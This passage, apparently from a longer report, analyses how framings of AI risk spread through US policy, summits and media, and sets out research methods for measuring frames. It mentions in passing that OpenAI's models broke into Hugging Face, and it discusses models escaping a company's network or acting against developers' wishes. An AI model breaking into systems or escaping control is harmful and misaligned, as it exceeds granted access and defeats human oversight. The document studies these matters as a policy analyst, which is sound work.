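A message can mobilize people without making its frame standard. Parents, for example, may demand age limits for chatbots without having a view on AI in general. A frame can also become standard without a mass movement, as the race frame did in Washington. Existential risk came last in the October 2025 test, a survey about petitions, yet over roughly the same period a growing number of members of Congress discussed human-level AI or loss of control in public. The survey result is therefore not a good reason to give up on getting officials to treat loss of control as a normal subject. It matters more for advocates who want to draw a crowd outside a legislature.

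Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophes. They compare linking these concerns to the way air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into "the environment". They concede that the effort could go no further than age restrictions. Testing whether a chatbot harms teenagers also differs from testing whether a model can break out of a company's network, so the law would have to give auditors a brief wide enough to cover both from the start.

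In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message, about jobs, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than push for political action.

Local votes on data centres in the United States provided a harder test than a survey in autumn 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, almost all of which the industry lost. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. This supports the claim that people act on harms they can see. It also shows how much a list of six themes can miss, since none of the six was about utility bills. The votes provide little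 evidence of public views on extinction, because the question on the ballot was whether to build.

The low score for existential risk may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues say the theme failed partly because nobody could picture it. Nine months after their test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gave people something to picture. Testing the same 18 messages again would show whether the incident changed the score.

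### Bold proposals and small wins

Advocates who agree on the subject still disagree about how much to ask for. MIRI's blunt demand for a worldwide halt is part of an old argument about radical flanks, the parts of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics. Defenders say a radical flank makes the rest of the movement look reasonable, so that a group asking for safety tests seems moderate beside one asking for a shutdown. Critics expect it to make the whole movement look foolish.

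The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested both ideas in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, although nothing about it had changed. Radical demands did not have this effect.

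MIRI combines a radical demand with conventional tactics, such as books, briefings and television interviews, so the 2022 experiments don't support the idea that its demand helps more moderate groups. If anything, they suggest that lawbreaking helps moderate groups but hurts the lawbreakers. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement behind them. Both findings can hold if people blame the radicals and think better of the moderates, but only if they can tell the groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments read a clear description of each group, whereas a busy congressional aide may remember only that "AI safety people" visited.

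Some people who work on AI policy in Washington prefer small wins for this reason. They say officials have little time and judge a proposal partly by how credible its supporters seem. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and "bombing data centres" became a stock example of an extreme idea. One policy specialist had heard people use the phrase in both ways the theory allows, sometimes to make a milder proposal sound sensible and sometimes to dismiss everyone worried about AI.

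In 2024 the favourite example of a small win was a set of rules in Biden's executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about them. The rules required an office to collect the information and legal authority to request it, and a later administration could expand both. Supporters compared the method to a ratchet, which turns only forwards. Trump then revoked the order. Because an order is easier to undo than a statute, this is stronger evidence against small orders than against small laws, but it shows that modest measures don't always last.

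Defenders of bold requests reply that Congress now passes few bills, and those it does pass tend to be major overhauls or enormous packages. One advocate asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none complained that ideas were too radical. They disliked visitors who were badly informed, had nothing specific to ask for or didn't understand how a proposal becomes law. However, some may have been too polite to tell an advocate that they found such ideas extreme.

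Neither side has compared officials who heard a bold request with similar officials who heard a modest one. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment on state legislators shows that such a comparison is possible.

### Can anyone predict what a message will do?

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, argued in 2026 that this dispute assumes a skill nobody has. Someone who says less or more than they believe in order to move the Overton window can know it will work only if they can predict how people will react, how others will react to those reactions, what opponents will conclude about the speaker's side, and whether opponents will take over the words. Manheim accepts that the window exists and moves, but that doesn't mean people can move it as they intend, just as most people with a theory about the economy can't use it to make money from changes in share prices.

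Manheim thinks success stories make skill at framing look more common than it is. Once most Americans supported gay marriage, it was easy to credit a particular frame, but nobody writes the history of clever frames that disappeared. Manheim's AI example is the effective altruism movement, where many people believed for years that AI could cause extinction but spoke publicly about milder dangers to stay respectable. When public interest rose almost overnight for other reasons, including ChatGPT, the movement's public position was weaker than its private one. Manheim advises usually saying what you think, so that people can respond and you learn which objections you have to answer.

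One reply is that honest speech and strategic speech are hard to separate. MIRI's book tells readers that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". A writer can believe this and also choose the phrase because it persuades people with no technical training. Someone who shouts an extreme slogan may also believe it. Manheim answers that the difference is one of degree, and that the criticism applies to speech whose main purpose is to change what other people will later find acceptable.

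Another reply is that some effects are predictable. The campaigners who petitioned the Associated Press over "illegal immigrant" expected other newsrooms to follow the agency, and they did. Manheim accepts that professional campaigns and legislative negotiations may be different, because the people in them find out quickly when they are wrong. Manheim also agrees that silence can be wise. Reporters laughed when someone raised Yudkowsky's essay at a White House briefing. That did Yudkowsky little harm, but it would have badly hurt a think-tank analyst who depends on officials' goodwill.

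The argument also applies to its own conclusion. If nobody can foresee what a message will do, nobody can know that plain speech will do better. Manheim partly admits this, conceding that the story about effective altruism is hindsight of the kind the argument warns against, and that years of building credibility probably helped. The argument still supports a narrower point, that someone who misleads people for strategic gain is certainly being dishonest for a benefit they can't estimate. That is a good reason not to shade the truth. It is much less useful for deciding which of several true things a group should put first, which is what most framing decisions are about.

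### "Defund the Police"

Manheim's main example outside AI is the slogan "defund the police". Activists across the United States used it to make demands of cities after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Some wanted to move part of the police budget to social services, and others wanted to abolish police forces. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defended the wording, pointing out that "reallocate" had never prompted a national conversation. According to the radical flank theory, the slogan should have made moderate reforms look like a compromise.

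Republicans instead attached the slogan to Democrats who had never used it, and moderate Democrats spent the next two years distancing themselves from it. In November 2021, voters in Minneapolis itself rejected, by about 56% to 44%, a plan to replace their police department.

The case is good evidence that opponents can take over a frame. The slogan named a remedy without specifying the details, and opponents supplied their own. The 2023 extinction statement named no remedy, which made it harder to attack but also gave officials less to implement.

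The "defund the police" case is weaker evidence that bold slogans fail. Nobody knows how police reform would have done under a duller name, and Ocasio-Cortez argued that campaigns with duller names had made no progress. Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020, which would have made it hard to win support for any cut to police budgets. Many activists also meant the slogan literally and were never seeking moderate reform. And people cite the case because it went wrong, just as they cite success stories because they went right, so it has the same selection problem.

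### From "safety" to "security"

Partners can weaken a frame without attacking it. The 2023 Bletchley summit was about AI safety. France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025, named it the AI Action Summit and made safety one of several themes. The final statement said that gaining the benefits of AI depended on "Trust and Safety", a phrase technology companies use for the teams that remove abusive posts. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, had described the earlier concern with catastrophe as "a bit of a science fiction moment". A government that signed the statement could truthfully say it supported AI safety, though not in the sense most people at Bletchley had meant.

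Institutions can also rename a frame and continue part of the work, as Britain and the United States did with their AI Safety Institutes in 2025.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| What ministers rejected | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Regulation and "censorship" in the name of security |
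| What continued | Tests of the most capable models | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| What they added | A team on criminal misuse | Study of foreign AI systems, and opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |

"Safety" had been a convenient word because it covered both biased software and human extinction, so people worried about either could support an institute with that name. The same breadth let British ministers choose which part to keep, and the present-harms frame lost more than the existential-risk frame did. The renamed institute said it would not focus on bias, but that July it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Critics had warned that talk of extinction would push bias off the agenda, and the institute did drop it, but in the name of national security.

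The name change was bearable for people who wanted governments to test dangerous models, because the testing routine continued. Hajer judges institutionalisation by such routines. But the word "security" directs attention to criminals, terrorists and hostile states, so the natural remedy is to protect good models from bad people. A model that acts against its developer's wishes does not fit this framing well, and officials who think in these terms may be slower to fund work on that problem once the people who remember the old name have left.

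### From "pause" to "pace"

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a pause in training that would have been easy to check. Laboratories did not stop training, and for three years "pause" mostly meant a demand that the leading companies refused.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to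 block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| | "Pause" in 2023 | "Pace" in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | All training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training runs that a government judges too risky |
| For how long | At least six months | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor |
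| Heads of leading laboratories | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign | Anthropic's wrote the plan, after OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's had backed a slowdown |
| How to tell whether it has happened | Training stops | Harder, because development continues at a speed nobody has fixed |

A supporter of the pause could call this progress. Executives who would not sign in 2023 now say publicly that AI is moving too fast, and they accept that a government might stop them. According to radical flank theory, the people who demanded a halt made pacing look moderate. The supporter could also call it dilution, because "pace" expresses the same worry without demanding a halt. The word's vagueness helps recruit people, as a loose storyline does, but it also lets a company claim to be pacing while it keeps building. The employees who signed in July may never have wanted a pause, in which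 case they didn't dilute their demand by asking for the pacing they thought right.

Anthropic's own delay shows that the word can describe a very small slowdown. Amodei announced in the November essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at the company continued during the delay.

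David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, soon called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour, such as rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In this counter-frame, the problem is large companies writing their own law, the cause is their self-interest, and the remedy is to refuse. Sacks doesn't have to address whether the models are dangerous, because the charge doesn't depend on the answer.

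The charge is plausible, because rich companies can afford auditors and waiting periods more easily than new ones, and the proposal came from the head of a leading laboratory. It explains less well why the plan would let a government block training, since the companies asking for the law have the most powerful models and would be blocked first. Supporters could weaken the charge by exempting small developers from some duties, as California's act does. They will find it harder to answer the objection that the best-known advocates of slowing down now run the companies they want to slow.

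## Measuring whether a frame has taken hold and what caused it

A supporter of the 2023 pause can call Amodei's plan a success or a dilution, because nobody said in advance what success would look like. Judging such claims requires knowing how far a frame has spread and what made it spread. Careful counting can measure the spread fairly well, but the cause is harder to establish because advocates rarely work alone and the events they respond to also change how people talk.

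### Choosing texts and writing a codebook

When researchers measure whether the existential-risk frame has taken hold in American newspapers, their choice of articles can determine the result. A search for "superintelligence" would miss articles that describe loss of control in other words, while a search for "AI" would return thousands of product announcements.

For *The Shifting Terms of Debate*, a chapter from a long study of American death penalty coverage, researchers found articles through the printed index of The New York Times, which the newspaper's staff had already sorted by subject. They used the index because keyword searches missed some relevant articles and returned many irrelevant ones. They read the index's short summaries, so they counted an argument only if it was central enough to appear in one. A researcher who also wants to study Congress needs a second collection, of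 hearings, speeches and bills, and should report the two results separately.

The next step is a codebook, the written rules for what readers should count. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) based their study of 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic on Entman's four parts of a frame. The same approach might give these entries for the existential-risk frame.

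| Part of the frame | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently escape its control | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice |
| Cause | Developers are building systems they cannot control | A thief uses an obedient model to steal data |
| Moral judgment | Carrying on gambles with everyone's lives | A company was careless with its customers |
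| Remedy | Slow, stop or control the most capable systems | Put warnings on chatbots |

The codebook might require an article to include the problem and at least one other part of the frame before it counts as using the frame. Coders should record labels in a separate column. An article about who sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force would then be recorded as using the label but not the frame. An article about models that nobody can switch off could count as using the frame even if it contains none of the usual labels.

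Researchers often confuse frames with topics. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) complains that some studies claim to find frames but only list topics. In *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) partly address this by splitting each of their five categories of generative AI news into a positive and a negative version. An article in the labour category, for example, can stress savings or lost jobs.

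None of the codebook's five categories covers extinction. That makes sense for a project on film and higher education, but anyone who used it to study AI news in general would miss the existential-risk frame, however common it was.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code the same sample without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the codebook is too vague or the frame is too hard to recognise.

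The percentage of matching answers can make agreement look better than it is, because coders sometimes match by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure that allows for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the coders, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people give yes-or-no answers on ten items and agree on six. Their disagreement is 0.4, the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.44, and alpha is only 0.095.

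The problem is worse for rare frames. Suppose two coders read 100 articles. Both find the existential-risk frame in the same three, each finds it in three more that the other rejects, and neither finds it in the remaining 91. They agree on 94% of the articles, but alpha is about 0.47, below the 0.70 standard set by Kessler and colleagues, because most of the agreement comes from articles where the frame is plainly absent.

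Coders can discuss their disagreements and improve the rules, but they should then measure their agreement on new articles, since they have already settled the old ones together. A high alpha shows only that the coders apply the rules in the same way. Two employees of an advocacy group, for example, might agree perfectly while both finding their employer's frame in articles that don't use it.

### Counting thousands of texts

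Once people can apply the codebook consistently, software can help apply it to a larger collection of texts. A dictionary, a list of words that signal a frame, takes little effort to use and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context. Graves-Sandriman searched British news articles for 235 words and phrases, then removed misleading matches by hand. A topic model groups words that tend to appear together. It can reveal subjects that nobody thought to look for, but a person still has to decide whether a group of words amounts to a frame.

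Language models can apply the codebook to whole articles. Kunjar and colleagues found that human coders consistently outperformed the large language models they tested, and that smaller models sometimes outperformed them as well. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed. A researcher can find out only by comparing a model with human coders on the texts being studied, preferably ones the model did not see in training.

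Even a fairly accurate model can distort the result when a frame is rare, for example if it catches 80% of the articles that use the frame but wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| True share of articles using the frame | Share the model reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10.7% |

The frame has become twice as common, but the model's figures show a rise of only 56%. If human checks have measured both kinds of error, a researcher can correct each figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the first row, (6.85 − 3) / (80 − 3) gives 5%. The checks should cover every period, because a model or word list that worked on articles from 2019 may do worse on those from 2026.

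### Frame share and the effective number of frames

The basic measure is the frame share, which is the fraction of texts about an issue in a given arena and period that use the frame. In 2000, for example, 134 of the 235 death penalty stories in The New York Times (57%) raised questions of fairness.

The number of articles using a frame can rise even when its share of coverage does not. After ChatGPT's release, the news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied published more than six times as many articles about AI. If 3% of those articles had used the existential-risk frame both before and after the release, the number using it would also have risen more than sixfold. Readers would have seen the frame far more often, but it would not have become more common relative to other frames.

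A second measure, the effective number of frames, describes how evenly a debate is divided:

*N* = exp(−Σ *s* ln *s*)

Here *s* is one frame's share of all frame uses, and ln is the natural logarithm. The shares add up to 1 even when some texts use several frames. Four equally common frames give exactly 4. If one frame has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the first contributes about 0.25 to the sum and each of the others about 0.23. The total is 0.94, and exp(0.94) is about 2.6, so the debate is about as concentrated as one between two or three equally common frames.

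CSET's counts from 2012 to 2020 give about 3.5 for its four frames, so none had displaced the others. But the measure covers only the frames on the researcher's list, and the great majority of CSET's articles used none of the four. Splitting one frame into two in the codebook also raises the number, even if the debate hasn't changed. A fall from 4 to 2.6 would look the same whichever frame was winning, so the number is useful only alongside each frame's share.

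### What the counts leave out

A frame can have a large share and still be weak, because its grade on the five-grade scale depends on who uses it and how. Coders should therefore record four more things.

Coders should note whether the writer uses the frame in their own voice or attributes it to someone else. They should also note when opponents use it. The list of opponents should be drawn up before coding begins, because it is tempting to reclassify anyone who adopts the frame as an ally.

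The spread of uses across sources also matters, and the effective number formula can measure it too. If a specialist newsletter accounts for 70 of 100 uses and three newspapers for ten each, the frame has about 2.6 effective sources.

The last measure is persistence, which researchers can assess by comparing the frame's share just after an incident with its share in quiet months. If the existential-risk frame jumped after the Hugging Face attack and returned to its old level by October, the attack did not give it a lasting place in the debate. In the death penalty case, fairness also accounted for more than half of the coverage in several later years.

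### Mapping who agrees with whom

Counts also don't show how speakers relate to one another. Leifeld's *Discourse Network Analysis* describes a way to map these relationships. Coders record who made each public statement, when they made it, which idea it concerned, and whether the speaker accepted or rejected that idea.

| | Models could escape control | America must win the race | Government should block risky training | Government should restrict chip exports |
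|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Silent |
| AI laboratory | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Chipmaker | Silent | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

In a congruence network, the strength of the link between two speakers is the number of ideas on which they take the same side. The safety group and the laboratory have a link of 2, the laboratory and the chipmaker have a link of 1, and the safety group and the chipmaker have none. A conflict network counts opposite positions instead, giving 1, 2 and 2 for the same three pairs. The laboratory agrees with the safety group on most questions, but it shares the race frame with the chipmaker. A count of topics would not show this, because it would link everyone who mentioned the race, whatever they thought of it.

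The same data can reveal frames. Leifeld links two positions when the same speakers hold both, and treats a tight cluster of positions as a frame. Repeating this for each year would show whether former opponents had begun to accept a frame's account of the problem. Leifeld usually ignores how often a speaker repeats a point within a period, because that depends largely on whom journalists choose to ask.

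The method covers only public statements, so the private memos that CeSIA writes for officials would not appear in the network, even if they had changed the positions it records.

### How researchers found the innocence frame

*The Decline of the Death Penalty*, by Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun, is an unusually thorough attempt to follow a frame from the news into policy. It describes the rise of an "innocence frame" in the American death penalty debate, the argument that a justice system handling thousands of cases will make mistakes and may execute the wrong person. People can accept this argument and oppose the death penalty in practice even if they think execution is morally right.

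The researchers coded all 3,939 summaries that the Times index listed under capital punishment from 1960 to 2005. They marked which of 65 arguments each summary contained and grouped the arguments under seven headings, including morality, cost and fairness. They also recorded whether the events or opinions in the story favoured the death penalty. Missouri's plan to execute a man with an intellectual disability counted as favourable, although the mother of his two victims had asked for mercy. In blind tests, the two coders agreed more than 90% of the time. Unlike an alpha, that percentage doesn't correct for chance agreement, but two coders choosing among 65 arguments would seldom pick the same one by luck.

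The Times published 30 stories about the death penalty in 1996 and 235 in 2000. A story's subject strongly predicted its tone. Of the stories about fairness that leaned for or against the death penalty, 81% leaned against it, while those about morality split almost evenly. The newspaper mentioned victims more often than defendants until the early 1990s, and defendants more often than victims after 1993.

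The underlying facts changed much less. Of the 123 people exonerated from death row by 2006, 76 had left death row before 1999. But major newspapers ran an average of three stories about each person exonerated between 1973 and 1991, compared with 40 about each person exonerated between 1999 and 2005. DNA testing is not the main explanation either, since it played a substantial part in only 19 of 130 exonerations up to 2008.

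Several arguments can become common at once without forming a single frame. Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun (2004), in *An Evolutionary Factor Analysis Approach to the Study of Issue-Definition*, therefore looked for arguments that rose and fell together:

1. They counted each argument's appearances in each year.
2. They took five years at a time and used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds shared patterns, to group the arguments.
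3. They kept an argument in a group only if its match with the group's pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.90.
4. They moved forward one year and repeated the analysis.
5. They called a group a lasting frame if it appeared again within the next two windows.
6. They multiplied each argument's match by its number of appearances and added up the results to measure the frame's strength.

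It can be useful to track which arguments appear together, as well as how often each one appears. The argument that the system is racist peaked at about the same height in 1987, in 1994 and in the late 1990s, so a simple count would treat the three peaks as equal. The first two times, the argument appeared mostly alone. The third time, it rose along with claims about innocence and error, as part of a broader case against the system.

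The method can also find patterns that are not there, because each window contains only five numbers for each argument. Two unrelated series of five random numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 4% of the time, so with dozens of arguments some will match by accident. Neighbouring windows share four of their five years, so an accidental match can easily appear twice. The growth in fairness stories is therefore stronger evidence for the innocence frame than the statistical grouping.

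### From coverage to death sentences

American courts imposed 317 death sentences in 1996 and 128 in 2005. To estimate how much of the decline came from news coverage, Baumgartner and colleagues calculated a "net tone" for each year, the number of stories favouring the death penalty minus the number against it. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

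| Factor in the previous year | Estimated change in death sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One more death sentence | 0.316 | 0.097 |
| One more point of net tone | 0.453 | 0.137 |
| One more point of net public support | 5.059 | 1.069 |
| A thousand more homicides | 0.817 | 1.437 |

Net tone fell 141 points, from +36 in 1992 to −105 in 2000. Multiplying 141 by 0.453 gives about 64 fewer death sentences in the first year. About a third (0.316) of any change carried over into the next year, and a third of that into the year after, so the full effect was about 1.46 times as large (1 / (1 − 0.316)), or 93 fewer death sentences a year.

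The researchers also tested whether real exonerations, rather than stories about them, had changed people's minds, and found no detectable effect. When they added exonerations to the model, which then covered a shorter period, the estimate for tone fell to 0.361 and became less certain, with a standard error of 0.210.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that a typical change in tone mattered almost four times as much as a typical change in homicides. That ratio is shaky because the estimate for homicides is so imprecise that their true effect could be zero or as large as that of tone.

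A bigger problem is that net tone measures events as well as arguments. A court ruling for a defendant counted as a story against the death penalty. If judges and prosecutors were already turning against the death penalty, coverage would have become more negative even if reporters had framed each case as before. Using the previous year's tone reduces this problem, and further tests found no sign that death sentences affected the tone, but neither rules out a common cause of both.

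The political scientist Robert Shapiro called the work superb in a 2009 review and found mostly small faults. He would have preferred that the researchers code what sources in the stories said rather than judge the overall tone, which is more subjective. He also noted that they left out television, where people got more of their news, and used national figures for decisions that states and local courts mostly made.

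Later researchers gave more weight to other causes. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, David McCord and Talia Roitberg Harmon compared cases from 1994, 2004 and 2014, a period in which death sentences fell from 310 to 73 a year. They attributed just over half of the fall to a drop in murders that could lead to a death sentence, because there were fewer murders overall, the Supreme Court excluded some offenders, and six states abolished the penalty. They attributed the rest to prosecutors, judges and juries changing their view of who deserved to die. In *The State of the Death Penalty*, Desai and Garrett (2019) found that fewer death sentences were much more strongly associated with states providing lawyers for capital trials than with falling homicides.

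Some of these causes may be effects of the innocence frame. A state might abolish the death penalty or pay for better lawyers because its legislators had begun to worry about executing innocent people. In that case, treating those reforms as separate causes would understate the frame's influence. A fall in murders is a rival explanation, because newspaper stories about wrongful convictions are unlikely to have caused it.

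An experiment by Dardis and colleagues avoids many of these problems. People read differently framed news stories, and the innocence frame affected their thoughts much more than the traditional moral frame did, especially among supporters of the death penalty. This is good evidence that the innocence frame can influence individuals, but the experiment can't show how many death sentences the frame prevented.

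None of this shows who made the frame common. Possible causes include Illinois Governor George Ryan's decision to halt executions, the 2000 presidential campaign, television crime dramas and university "innocence projects", in which students and professors looked for wrongful convictions. The Opportunity Agenda, an American social justice organisation, stresses advocates' coalition-building, research and work with the press. Baumgartner and colleagues think that these forces reinforced one another and that identifying a single cause is impossible and unimportant. That may be true for a historian, but a donor deciding whether to pay for the next campaign needs to know whether the last one made a difference.

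### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

ChatGPT is the main rival explanation when people claim to have made AI risk a normal subject. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay in TIME and the extinction statement all appeared within six months of its release in November 2022. Someone who simply compared 2022 with 2023 could attribute the whole rise in concern to ChatGPT or to any one of the three.

ChatGPT could have produced much of the rise without any campaign. It let people try a capable AI system, gave editors a reason to assign reporters to the subject, and set off visible competition between companies. It may also have prompted the campaigns, since Hinton and MIRI had new reasons to speak publicly and more people willing to listen.

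Some of the concern about AI predates ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times, published by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz years before ChatGPT appeared, which found growing worry about losing control of AI. A researcher who ignored that trend would credit ChatGPT, or a campaign, with growth that was already under way.

Many studies of AI news can't separate these causes because they have no earlier coverage to compare against. Kessler and colleagues' collection begins in November 2022. Graves-Sandriman searched a database going back to 1970, but the earliest article on generative AI in the sample dates from 13 March 2023, because the search required a term such as "generative AI" in the headline or opening. Studies that search for a new label will usually have this problem.

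The effects of ChatGPT and the campaigns may also have depended on each other. Suppose a campaign alone would have added nothing to a frame's share, ChatGPT alone would have added two percentage points, and both together would have added ten. The campaign's contribution is eight points if we count ChatGPT's effect first, but zero if we count the campaign's first. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the rise the campaign caused.

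### Trends and the order of events

An interrupted time series makes better use of the period before an event. The researcher measures the frame share every month, fits a line to the months before the event, and looks for a change afterwards:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D* + error

In this equation, *y* is the frame share, *t* is the month, *T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the event, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is any change in the slope. If concern about AI had been rising steadily since 2016, *b* would account for that rise, so it would not be counted as an effect of ChatGPT.

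The method can show that something changed at a particular time, but it can't separate the effects of events that happened close together, and the events of spring 2023 were only days or weeks apart. Comparing similar countries helps. Suppose the existential-risk frame's share rose from 2% to 6% in a country where a group campaigned, and from 2% to 5% in a similar country where nobody did. ChatGPT reached both, so the campaign's effect is closer to one percentage point than to four. Even that estimate assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed equally and that the campaign's message didn't cross the border.

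Vector autoregression models several time series at once, such as the use of a frame by newspapers, the public and Congress. It predicts each series from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. If earlier newspaper coverage improves the prediction of what Congress will say, statisticians say that coverage "Granger-causes" Congress's statements. Schiff used this kind of model to test whether the public or Congress moved first.

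Despite the name, this is evidence of which came first, not proof of cause. Sales of Christmas trees rise before Christmas every year but don't cause it. Similarly, journalists might write about a bill because they know that a hearing is coming. The model also needs a lot of data. Five series with four months of history each would require 21 estimates per equation, and there were only 48 full months between ChatGPT's release and the end of November 2026. Weekly data would help, but only if people use the frame often enough for weekly figures to be informative.

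### Documents and interviews

Process tracing is the close study of a single case. The investigator lists the steps that must have happened if an explanation is true, then looks for evidence of each one. Suppose a group claims that its briefing led a senator to add a shutdown requirement to a bill. If the bill's first draft was written before the briefing and contained the requirement, the claim is false. If the briefing came first, the claim could be true, but so could other explanations. An email showing that an aide pasted the group's wording into the draft would be much stronger evidence, especially if the wording had not appeared anywhere else.

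A good investigator tests rival explanations just as carefully, checking whether the senator's staff had seen the same idea in a newspaper, a company's proposal or another state's law. Process tracing can establish that a group influenced one decision, which statistics seldom can, but not that the group usually has such influence. It also depends on records that officials may not keep or release.

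The "bellwether" method uses interviews with well-placed people, such as senior legislative staff, editors and lobbyists, who tend to know where policy is heading. Many of them should have no special connection to the issue. The interviewer tells them only that the conversation will cover current policy, not which subject is of most interest. The first questions are open, such as which technology problems Congress will deal with in the next two years. If several people bring up loss of control unprompted, the frame is on their minds. If they discuss it only after the interviewer mentions it, they may just be polite or well informed.

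Interviews before and after a campaign can reveal a change that has not yet reached speeches or laws. They are weaker evidence of what caused the change, because an editor may not remember where an idea came from and an official may prefer to credit their own judgment. But interviewees' answers can suggest where to look for documents. If six people name the same briefing without prompting, process tracing could begin with that briefing.

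### Frames that nobody remembers

All these methods mislead if researchers apply them only to successful campaigns. Suppose 100 groups campaign for a new frame, 90 of them with a catchy slogan. Nine of those 90 succeed, as does one of the ten without a slogan. Someone who studies only the ten successes will find that 90% had a slogan and may recommend one. But the success rate was 10% with or without a slogan. Manheim sees this flaw in success stories about framing.

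The death penalty study avoids part of the problem. Its researchers followed 65 arguments, including many that never became prominent, and defined them in terms that could apply in any year. But they chose an issue on which the debate had changed dramatically, then argued that if such a moral issue could change, virtually any could. One successful case can't support that conclusion, which would require a sample of issues chosen before anyone knew whether the debate on them would change.

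People who study AI debates could start such a sample now. They could list every frame that AI groups are promoting at the end of 2026, record how much each group is spending, and check all the frames again in 2029, including those nobody mentions any more.

### A test to fix in advance

An advocacy group can hold itself to the same standard by publishing a test before its campaign begins. Suppose a group wants state legislators to treat loss of control as a normal policy problem. The numbers below are examples, and the group would have to justify its own.

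| Part of the test | What the group writes down in advance |
|---|---|
| Texts | A random sample of 400 speeches, hearings and bills on AI from 2026, and another from 2028 |
| Coding | Two outsiders who don't know the dates of the texts or who paid for the campaign, with an alpha of at least 0.70 |
| Frame share | A rise from 5% to at least 10% |
| Strength | At least a third of uses in the speaker's own voice, and at least a fifth by legislators on a list of opponents |
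| Persistence | A share of at least 8% in months without a major AI incident |
| Cause | 13% of the offices that receive briefings use the frame by the end of 2028, against 10% of those that don't |

A rise from 5% to 10% is unlikely to be due to chance if each sample has 400 texts, but it easily could be if each has 100.

The last row is the hardest to arrange and the most useful. The group would choose at random which offices to brief, as Schiff and Schiff did with their emails, so ChatGPT, news coverage and incidents would affect briefed and unbriefed offices about equally. A difference between 10% and 13% could easily be due to chance among the 535 voting members of Congress, but not among the 7,300 state offices that Schiff and Schiff contacted. Legislators who receive a briefing may pass the frame on to colleagues who don't, which would make the group's effect look smaller than it was.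 Briefing every office in some states and none in others would reduce that problem, but it would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

The group should also say what each bad result would mean:

- If alpha is below 0.70, the test has failed to measure the frame, and the group can claim nothing.
- If the label spreads but the frame doesn't, the campaign has failed, however often legislators say "superintelligence".
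- If the share rises equally in offices with and without briefings, the frame has taken hold but the group has no evidence that its briefings helped.
- If the share rises only after incidents, the incidents deserve the credit.
- If legislators accept the danger but use it to argue for building AI faster, the group has spread half of its frame and may have done harm.

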